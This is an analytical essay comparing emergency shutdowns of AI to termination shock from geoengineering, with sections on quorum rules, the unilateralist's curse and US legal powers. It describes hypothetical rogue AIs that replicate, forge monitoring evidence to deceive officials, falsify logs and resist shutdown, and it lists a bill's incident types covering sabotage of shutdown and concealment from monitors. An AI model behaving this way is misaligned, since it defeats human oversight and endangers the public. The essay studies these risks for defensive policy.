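Wildlife may suffer more from the speed of warming than from the amount, because a species can survive a changing climate if it moves fast enough. Ecologists used four climate models to test a fairly modest geoengineering programme, in which aircraft release a quarter as much sulphur dioxide each year as the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, starting in 2020 and stopping in 2070. To stay at the same temperature in the decade after the programme stopped, a typical land species would have to move 10.4 kilometres a year. In response to recent warming, the animals that researchers have measured have shifted by an average of only 1.7 kilometres a year. On 29% of the land, temperature and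 rainfall zones would also move in sharply different directions, more than twice as fast as without geoengineering, so a species that followed one would lose the other.

Recent work pays more attention to temporary interruptions. SRM360's 2026 explainer *What Is Termination Shock?* describes simulations by Farley and colleagues (2024) of a programme that begins in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C. If the programme stopped permanently after some decades, temperatures would rebound over about ten years. A one-year interruption would lose only 20% of the cooling, and the cooling would recover quickly once the flights resumed.

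Most of these models still leave out the politics and accidents that would cause a stop. In *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) argue that smooth scenarios cannot represent termination shock, because geoengineering makes the climate depend on events that happen within months, such as a change of government or an economic crisis. They warn that studying mostly best cases could systematically mislead decision-makers.

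### Can anyone prevent the shock?

Parker and Irvine think governments would have several chances to prevent the shock, because it occurs only if three things all happen. The particles must be offsetting a lot of warming, the flights that release them must stop suddenly, and the flights must stay stopped for many months.

A small solar geoengineering programme would carry little risk. Half of the eventual warming returns within a decade, so stopping a programme that masked 0.4°C of warming would cause about 0.2°C of extra warming in the following decade. Parker and Irvine treat that as roughly the threshold for a shock. A large programme could end safely if governments phased it out over about 50 years for each degree. MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith, in *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change*, likewise found that operators could keep the warming gradual by adjusting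 the cooling.

If something did stop the flights, other countries would have several months to replace them. A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so terrorists would struggle to disable it, although a cyberattack might succeed. The programme would also be cheap for a large country. At the highest estimates available in 2018, the equipment would cost about $50 billion and the flights $12.5 billion a year. Even if the output of the United States or China fell by 70%, compared with the 21% Europe lost in the Second World War, either could run the programme alone for less than 1% of its remaining output.

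*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) had already described a case in which backups might not help. In its scenario, a pandemic or nuclear war leaves every country unable to continue the flights, and temperatures rise by several degrees in a decade while people are already struggling to survive. Trade has ended, and survivors are farming by hand as their fuel and fertiliser run out. They don't know which crops to plant, because the scientists who could have told them are gone, and the right seeds may be on another continent. Baum and colleagues think the survivors might adapt, but they could not rule out human extinction.

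They also noticed that a stable programme could be more dangerous in this respect than an unstable one. If a single country ran the programme against everyone else's wishes, it might stop before it had hidden much warming, and other countries could step in. A broad coalition could keep it going for generations, so by the time a disaster large enough to stop it struck, the hidden warming would be enormous.

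In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) call this latent risk, meaning a danger that lies dormant until something else goes wrong. They doubt that governments would behave as sensibly as Parker and Irvine assume. For example, three billion extra doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. After a nuclear war, officials might care more about food than about aerosol flights, and the spare aircraft might be damaged or grounded. Pressure to cut costs also discourages people from maintaining backups.

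A slow phase-out is also risky because it gives a catastrophe more time to happen. Tang and Kemp cite one model's estimate of a 0.9% annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war during a 50-year phase-out would be about 36%. Such estimates are few and vary widely, but even a much lower annual risk would add up over 50 years.

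The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could force a stop and that the resulting warming would compound it. Tang and Kemp accept that the worst outcome would require both a global calamity and a very large programme. Parker and Irvine have the better case on terrorism, local disasters and ordinary political disputes, but their critics are right that a low probability is not very reassuring if the shock would come when people were least able to cope.

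That objection is much stronger for AI. A climate programme would stop during a catastrophe only through bad luck, but officials would shut down AI because they believed a catastrophe was under way. People would therefore lose their AI systems while already dealing with an emergency.

### Services that people rely on

The most obvious harm from stopping AI is the loss of what it does for people. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Some businesses already worry about losing their suppliers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a survey in which 74% of respondents feared losing access to services, amid concern in Britain and Europe that the US government might cut off cloud computing. Proton, which ran the survey,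 sells alternatives to American services and benefits from that fear. The survey also measures worry, which is a poor guide to how well a firm would cope.

Actual AI outages have been fairly mild. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT partly failed for much of the day after a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Many people were annoyed and some lost a day's work, but they carried on once the service came back. This was an ordinary outage because the service had not been holding back a danger that grew while it ran. It is weak evidence about a general AI shutdown, since users could switch to a rival and expected ChatGPT to return within hours.

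An outage of AI services would affect people sooner than an interruption to geoengineering. SRM360 contrasts geoengineering with a power grid, whose failure people feel almost immediately. An interruption to geoengineering would do little harm for months, because particles would still be in the air eight months later. AI services are more like the grid, since a hospital that uses AI to read scans loses that help the moment the system stops.

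But AI can also hide a gradual loss of human skill, and that does resemble hidden warming. Some evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors there found such growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they did without its help afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop.

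If the doctors did lose some skill, nobody would have noticed while the AI was running. An outage would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system, at least until the doctors got back into practice. The loss of skill would grow as experienced staff retired and their replacements learned the job with AI from the start. By analogy with Baum and colleagues' durable coalition, a very reliable AI service might do the most damage when it finally stopped, because people would have had the least practice working without it.

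### Defences that AI runs

AI also holds back threats without removing them. Cyber security is the clearest example and the closest match to geoengineering. An AI system that blocks break-ins does not stop people from attempting them, and the attackers may become more numerous and more skilled while the number of successful attacks stays flat.

Suppose a large company faces 1,000 attempted break-ins a month. Its older defences would stop 90% of them, and its AI stops 99%. A few years later there are 10,000 attempts a month, but the AI has improved and stops 99.9%.

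| | Attempts a month | Successful with AI | Successful without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| A few years later | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The company has the same number of break-ins in both years, but losing the AI has become ten times as dangerous. A manager who judged the company's dependence by break-ins would miss this change. The older defences would probably also get worse if the company stopped paying for them.

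The attackers might keep their own AI. ITPro reports warnings that ransomware gangs and state-backed groups increasingly use AI, and criminals abroad would have no reason to obey a shutdown order. Attackers could also act much faster than the climate would change if geoengineering stopped. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, which is less time than geoengineering particles would take to thin by 2%.

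It is unclear how much real defences depend on AI today. Without its AI tools, Hugging Face would presumably still have reconstructed the attack, but some days later. Such a delay is serious during an attack, though much less serious than a total loss of protection. Many companies still have firewalls, software updates and human analysts. The danger would grow if firms replaced their analysts, or if attacks became too fast for people to follow.

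OpenAI wants AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If an order to stop a rogue model also stopped the monitors, officials would be less able to tell whether the shutdown had worked.

Tang and Kemp note that a geoengineering programme would need so much data and such constant adjustment that operators might one day have an advanced learning system run it. Shutting down AI could then cause a termination shock in the original sense, though people would have several months to take over the flights.

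### When the machines come back on

A shutdown may suppress a threat without removing it, much as particles in the stratosphere can cool the planet without removing the greenhouse gases that warm it. In that case, the danger returns when people restore the power and the networks, as the botnet in Egypt did in 2011.

A few surviving copies could be enough for a rogue AI to recover, because software that copies itself grows exponentially. Suppose the AI has 10,000 copies, and a shutdown and clean-up remove 99% of them. If the remaining 100 double every day after the restart, the AI will be back to 10,000 in less than a week. If the clean-up is a hundred times as thorough and leaves a single copy, recovery takes about 13 days, only about a week longer.

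This assumes that the AI can spread as easily as before. If engineers use the shutdown to fix the flaws that let it into new machines, the copies may double much more slowly or not at all. Those repairs could do more good than removing another few hundred copies. Geoengineering also buys time, which is wasted if nobody cuts emissions in the meantime.

The comparison fails in two ways. Hidden warming has a ceiling, because temperatures rebound towards the level they would have reached anyway. In the 11-model experiment, temperatures in most models were still slightly below that level at the end, since the oceans had absorbed less heat while sunlight was dimmed. A rogue AI has no such ceiling and could return in greater numbers than before. It might also have learned from the first attempt to stop it.

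The other difference is how slowly people can end the measure. Gradual change is the best protection against termination shock, and it would also help after an internet shutdown. Engineers could reconnect a few networks at a time, watch them for signs of the AI, and disconnect them again if it appeared. But people can phase out geoengineering over decades because it continues to cool the planet and costs little, while an internet shutdown does harm every day. By the rough formula that puts the loss at $8 billion a day for the United States, two days would cost more than a year of geoengineering flights.

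Officials would therefore face a conflict that climate planners don't. Hospitals and security teams would need their systems back as soon as possible, but a fast restart would give any surviving copies of the AI more machines to spread to. Restoring the defences first would ease this conflict, provided they were free of the AI.

### When the backup runs the same model

Parker and Irvine's confidence rests largely on spare equipment. If one country's aircraft stopped flying, another country's could take over, and there would be months to arrange it. Companies can make similar arrangements for AI by paying for a second service and switching to it when the first one fails.

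The benefit of a second AI service depends on whether the two services fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both run the same model and the model causes the outages, they will go down together, and the company will be without AI for the full 1%, or nearly 88 hours a year.

If officials shut down an AI model because it has escaped human control, they have reason to distrust every other copy of it, including copies in hospitals and security firms that have behaved well. Keeping backups in different cities or buying them from different resellers would protect against fires and power cuts, but it wouldn't remove this reason for distrust. This is less of a problem with spare aircraft for releasing sulphur dioxide, because engine trouble in one plane is little evidence of trouble in the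 others, and the sulphur dioxide behaves the same way whoever releases it.

A model from another developer would be a better backup, though both models may depend on the same infrastructure. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and its rival Claude for several hours because both relied on Cloudflare's network. There are also few suppliers to choose from. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the AI model providers that the firms reported.

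The shutdown order could disable firms' backups as well as the model they normally use. An order against one model would leave its rivals running, so a firm whose backup uses a different model might notice only a dip in quality. An order to close whole data centres could stop every model in them, and a blackout would also stop a firm's own machines once its generators ran out of fuel. Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model during its investigation worked because the model came from a different source and the power was still on.

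Backups can help in an ordinary outage or a narrow shutdown of one model. They would mostly not help in a drastic shutdown unless they needed no AI at all. Older software could do some of the work if it had power. Trained staff could do more, but only if they had kept in practice, and an employer who trusts the AI has little reason to pay for that practice.

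## What if any one actor can trigger a shutdown alone?

The more actors who can order a drastic shutdown alone, the more likely one of them will do so against the judgement of the rest. They may disagree because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but read the evidence differently. Economists and philosophers have studied both problems, often using solar geoengineering as the example.

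### The free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) pointed out that geoengineering has almost the opposite problem. It is so cheap that one country could cool the whole planet alone, and other countries would find the cooling hard to undo. The country that wants the most cooling therefore decides for everyone. Weitzman called this country the free driver.

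In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling, x, and loses more the further the actual amount, y, is from it. Too much cooling may be worse than too little, so the two errors have different weights:

loss = λ(y − x) if there is too much cooling

loss = (1 − λ)(x − y) if there is too little

Weitzman suggested setting λ at 3/4, which makes an excess three times as bad as an equal shortfall. Suppose five countries with equal populations want cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1°C. Since cooling costs nothing in the model, the fifth country provides the full 1°C. It has no loss, but the losses of the other four add up to 2.1. The best amount for the group is 0.2°C, with a total loss of 0.5. No cooling would result in a total loss of 0.55, which is still far better than the free driver's choice.

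Weitzman's remedy is a voting rule under which countries could increase the cooling only with three quarters of the votes, but one quarter would be enough to reduce it. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.2°C. Only three would vote for 0.4°C, so the cooling would stay at 0.2°C. Weitzman proved that this kind of rule always produces the amount of cooling with the smallest total loss, provided every country weighs the two errors in the same way. But Weitzman also called the proposal naive and had no good explanation for why a country would agree to be bound by it.

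A similar rule for AI emergencies would make a shutdown harder to start than to end. That makes sense if an unnecessary shutdown is the worse mistake, but it is backwards if ending a shutdown too early would let the AI spread again.

### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the theory on students at the University of Bologna, in six sessions of 24. The students worked in pairs, and each pair had to agree on its decisions. The researchers never mentioned the climate and called the activity "production".

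In each round, a pair received 150 tokens and could buy up to 15 units of production at 4 tokens each. Every pair had a target for the group's total production and lost 10 tokens for each unit the total was above or below that target. In the main part of the experiment, six pairs played together for 15 rounds. Two pairs had a target of 2, two had a target of 6, and two had a target of 10. A total of 6 would have earned the group the most.

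The average total was 9.8, almost exactly what the free-driver theory predicts. The pairs with the highest target bought 86% of the units and earned 65% more than the pairs with the lowest target. The groups earned 82% of the maximum they could have earned together.

In half the sessions, pairs could also buy negative units, which cancelled other pairs' production. This represents counter-geoengineering, in which one country warms the planet to undo another's cooling. The average total fell to 5.97, close to the ideal of 6, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or lower in about 23% and 15 or higher in about 16%. Whatever their target, pairs did worse than they had without this option. The groups earned only 34% of the maximum, while under the experiment's payoff rules they would have earned 75% if nobody had bought anything.

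That result is a reason to be wary of relying on countries to restrain each other. According to *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018), a state that could credibly threaten counter-geoengineering would effectively have a veto over geoengineering. But in the laboratory, the power to cancel other pairs' production mostly caused chaos, because nobody could predict what the others would do. Something similar might happen if some countries withdrew internet routes to contain an AI while others restored them. The connection could become too unreliable for the people fighting the AI to use, but not stay down long enough to stop the AI.

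Real governments have more options than the students, who could not talk to the other pairs. In two other versions of the game from the same experiment, which Ghidoni and colleagues reported separately in 2023, players could pay each other to produce less. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reports that the payments worked best under a treaty-like arrangement in which the players who wanted the most production could receive offers but not make them.

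### Would a country really geoengineer alone?

Some researchers think the free driver is unlikely outside a laboratory. Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, called the fear of countries acting alone "largely misplaced". Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, examined a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. The programme would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft that do not exist yet, and only about ten countries could build them. Of those countries, they think only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition.

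SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* adds that even these two would have good reasons not to. A country that went ahead would pay for the flights and might face sanctions or even military strikes. Those burdens would come quickly and fall on that country alone, while the benefits would take years to appear and the whole world would share them. Horton wrote this article too, so the three sources are not independent, but the point about the missing aircraft is easy to check.

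A company can begin trying to cool the planet on its own, but a noticeable effect still seems to require a state. Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits", has 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Stardust, which is developing reflective particles, is much better funded, but *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that it wants governments as its customers.

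These arguments are only partly reassuring about AI shutdowns. A government that wants to black out a region does not have to spend years building aircraft, and it could finish before other countries could object. A leader who believes an AI is about to cause a catastrophe also expects to benefit immediately rather than years later. However, the damage a country would do to itself should deter it from a blackout much more than from geoengineering.

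### When the measure hurts its user

The free-driver argument depends on the measure having low costs for whoever uses it. Heyen and Tavoni discuss a two-country model in which high enough costs lead the countries to free ride instead of free driving, and do too little.

In Bologna, a unit of production cost 4 tokens and could save a pair 10, so the pairs with the highest target kept buying. If a unit had cost 11 tokens, no pair would have gained by buying one. Every pair would have wanted another to buy it, because each of the first two units would still have saved the six pairs 60 tokens in total.

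A country that shuts down its own data centres or internet is in much the same position. It bears nearly all the cost, which could be around $8 billion a day for the United States. Other countries benefit because the AI has fewer places to run, and each would prefer its neighbours to go first. If the AI has already spread abroad, the first country to act may suffer the losses and still not be safe. For measures like these, the greater danger is that governments do too little or act too late.

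Free driving is more plausible when the harm falls on others. A high-altitude nuclear burst over other countries is a clear example, because the attacker's own grid might survive. A government that depends little on the internet, or already wants its citizens offline, would also lose less by shutting it down.

The person who orders a shutdown may not suffer from it either, even if it does great harm to the country. A national leader can black out a distant region without losing electricity at home, and an official may expect more blame for ignoring a real emergency than for reacting to a false one. A free driver inside a government may therefore be a bigger problem than a free-driving country.

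### The unilateralist's curse

Shutdowns could be too frequent even if nobody was selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action alone and judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. A harmful action will be taken if even one of them is too optimistic about it, which becomes more likely as the number of people who can act grows.

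The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A real example may be the release of a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 by Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

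P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with 20. Even if nobody is biased or reckless and the average estimate is about right, the group acts too often because one person's overly high estimate is enough to trigger action.

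The same problem can prevent a good action if any one person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology, in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. A worldwide internet shutdown would have this problem because it requires nearly every government to take part. If 20 governments had to agree, and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that they all would is only about 36%.

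### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and people can still disagree after seeing the same facts.

Someone who can't consult the others can allow for the curse by asking, "If I am the only one who wants to do this, what have the others noticed?" In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, rather than above zero. Four people should require an estimate of 1. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But to correct for the curse, a person needs to know roughly how many others could act, which an official in an emergency may not know.

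The third remedy is to defer to the group even when one disagrees. People could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because a single person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. But nobody would accept that rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement.

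Deciding who gets a vote is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to act may vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability to act. The people an action would affect may also deserve a say. If the action were a blackout, they could include every patient who needs an electrical device at home, and nobody could poll them in time.

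The most serious objection is that many people in history were right to defy the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have kept secret. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because other pressures made people too obedient. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the historical record as a reason to reject their principle.

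This objection is weaker for shutdowns. Ellsberg gave people information and let them decide what to do with it, whereas someone who orders a blackout makes the decision for everyone. A government can let any engineer raise an alarm and still require several people to approve cutting the power.

### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose five officials judge each alarming situation independently. Each has a 5% chance of seeing an emergency where there is none, and an 80% chance of recognising a real one. The number who must agree makes a great difference:

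| Officials who must agree | False alarms that cause a shutdown | Real emergencies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 99.97% |
| Two | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 94% |
| Four | 0.003% | 74% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 33% |

If any one of the five officials can trigger a shutdown, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, because all five must stay calm to avoid one. If all five must agree, the chance of detecting a real emergency is only 0.8^5, or about 33%. Requiring three is a good compromise because three officials rarely make the same mistake by chance, while a real emergency usually convinces at least three.

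The right number of officials to require also depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose only one scare in 1,000 is real. If any one official could act alone, there would be about 226 unnecessary shutdowns for each real emergency. If three had to agree, there would be between one and two.

Suppose again that each shutdown kills 10,000 people and that acting in a real emergency saves one million on average. Over 1,000 scares, letting any one official act would kill about 1.3 million more people than it saved. Requiring two would save about 760,000 lives overall, three about 920,000, four about 730,000, and all five about 320,000.

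Three is therefore the best choice with these numbers, but other numbers can give a different answer. If the AI threatened all eight billion people, the same calculation would favour letting any one official act, because missing even a few real emergencies would do so much harm. The objections to using enormous stakes to justify frequent blackouts apply here too. A larger quorum can also take longer to assemble, and the table doesn't include the harm caused by delay.

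A false alarm in Hawaii on January 13, 2018 showed the danger of letting one person trigger an emergency measure. An employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the islands. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Afterwards it required a second person to confirm an alert. Nobody had planned how to retract a false alert, and that oversight would have done much more harm if the alert had also cut off the electricity.

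### When everyone sees the same false evidence

The figures for the five officials assume that their mistakes are independent. This may be roughly true if each has different information, but an AI that has broken into a monitoring system could show all of them the same forged evidence.

Suppose this happened in 2% of false alarms and the forgery convinced everyone. The rate of unnecessary shutdowns under the three-official rule would rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, about 18 times as high. Requiring all five to agree would barely help, because all five would have seen the forgery. An AI could also hide an emergency, as the agent in the white paper by Colgan and colleagues does by falsifying logs. If it fooled everyone in 30% of real emergencies, the officials could detect at most 70% of them, however many voted.

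Separate sources of evidence might solve this problem, but adding more voters doesn't. Five agencies that read the same company's logs are not much better than one. An engineer who checks the electricity meter at the site, or a network company that measures the traffic leaving it, adds new evidence, as long as the AI can't alter those readings too.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, weighed the evidence this way on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Ground radar, which worked separately from the satellites, then showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Having ten officers watch the same satellite screen would not have provided independent confirmation, because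 they would all have seen the same five missiles.

But an AI, unlike sunlight, could tailor a false alarm to the people judging it. If it knew that officers considered five missiles too few for a real attack, it could show them 500. It might also choose its targets according to the voting rule. It would have to deceive only one of five officials to cause an unnecessary shutdown if any one could act alone, or to prevent a necessary shutdown if all five had to agree. Another advantage of requiring a majority is that the AI would have to deceive at least three officials in either case.

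### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Officials may agree that an attack is real and still disagree about who is behind it. RAND explored this in an exercise it ran four times, starting in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In two-hour sessions, 50 participants played the president's top national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

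At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

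The participants' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case China also moved against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for a conflict with China while also asking for its close cooperation.

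A simple vote on whether there is an emergency is therefore inadequate. All five officials could correctly recognise an attack and still choose a response that helped the AI. A rogue AI that left false evidence of Chinese involvement might turn the two countries best able to stop it against each other.

Attribution can be slow even without such deception, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. So the participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These steps are also much less harmful than a general shutdown.

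In every run, participants doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous, so that they could shut down only those. But fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they discussed ways to strike back, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate any of this.

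They also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. The unilateralist's curse would be very strong then, because millions of people could each decide that a nearby robot or phone mast was a threat.

The exercise tells us more about what officials would want to know than about what they would do. It was short, and RAND told participants who the attacker was after one imaginary week, so it could not measure how often a real government would blame the wrong attacker. Smith and colleagues plan further runs with more detailed response options, and some participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether better attribution leads people to choose less drastic measures.

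## Who may order a shutdown, and who should?

No American official has clear legal authority to black out a region or close the internet because of a rogue AI. Several older laws come close to granting it, and in June 2026 the government apparently used one of them to take two AI models offline within hours. Members of Congress want a narrower power to make AI companies stop their own systems, but their bills had not become law by mid-November. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

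### Existing powers over networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a disaster or other national emergency. To close wire facilities, which would probably include most of the cables that carry the internet, the president must first proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it on the internet.

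A rogue AI could easily qualify as a national emergency, but its attack would be hard to call a war if no country were behind it. The president's power to close the networks would therefore depend on whom officials blamed. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants who suspected China treated the attack as an act of war. A government that wrongly blamed China would have a firmer legal basis for a shutdown than one that correctly blamed an AI.

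In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a cyber security bill that opponents called the "internet kill switch". It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and phone companies, to take protective measures. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would end after 30 days unless the president extended them. The sponsors argued that the bill's powers were narrower than those in section 706. Lieberman weakened their case by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

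A committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In February 2011, just after Egypt had cut off its own internet access, the sponsors tried again with a version that explicitly denied the president any power to shut down the internet. That version also failed, so the broader 1942 power is still law.

The US government does have a working procedure for shutting down mobile phone service. After the London bombings of July 2005, the authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. Officials and companies then agreed on Standard Operating Procedure 303, which covers how to verify a shutdown request, pass it to the carriers and restore service. Most of the text is secret, and a federal appeals court sided with the government in 2015 when a privacy group tried to obtain it. The procedure still shows that officials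 can settle the practical details of a shutdown in advance. Colgan and colleagues find this kind of planning missing for AI.

### Existing powers over electricity

The emergency provisions of the Federal Power Act exist mainly to keep electricity flowing. Under section 202(c), the Energy Secretary can order power stations to run and utilities to connect and deliver power. In 2025 the Energy Department used this section to keep ageing power stations open past their planned closing dates. The section doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. A lawyer could argue that sending a data centre's power elsewhere amounts to disconnecting it, but this would be a new reading of the law, and the data centre's owner could challenge it.

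Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order whatever emergency measures the grid needs, without notice or a hearing. An imminent cyberattack on the grid is enough to justify the declaration. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

The agent in the white paper breaks into utilities, so section 215A might justify disconnecting its data centre. It wouldn't justify this if the agent attacked only hospitals, because orders under the section must protect the grid. The law refers to a "malicious act", and lawyers could dispute whether an AI acting without human direction can commit one. Even a valid order to disconnect the site would leave its diesel generators running.

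The courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route, can move fairly quickly when a request is narrow. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers before their owners knew about it. But the investigators already knew which servers to clean, and the code did nothing to evade removal while the judge considered the request.

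### The order against Anthropic's models

The United States came closest to ordering an AI shutdown on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department, acting under none of these laws, told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

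The department was probably relying on export controls, which it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. These controls let it require a licence by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. But Rozenshtein notes that it is far from clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow flaw that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these, and other public models could reveal them too. The government had reversed the order by July 9, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez,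 2026).

The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model very quickly if the developer runs it on its own servers and obeys. It also shows the drawbacks of using a law written for another purpose. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. None of this proves that officials were punishing the company, but they published no standard against which anyone could check the order. Export-control law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review.

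### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down its own system. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The incident brought the bill attention but probably had little influence on its wording, because the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

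The Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, to develop. The company must offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports a lawyer's view that few companies would reach that figure. The Secretary could change these definitions every year. The Act would not authorise a blackout or an internet shutdown.

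Those limits exclude the white paper's agent on leased hardware. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns far less than $500 million from it and doesn't sell access to it. The original developer may be large enough but has no control over the agent. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation with technical control of a kill switch may not be the AI's developer, yet the Act would give the Secretary no power over the data centre, the network carriers or the utility. The limits would also exclude a new company with a dangerous model and little revenue.

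An order would require one of four kinds of incident:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
2. Unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. Concealment, in which the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

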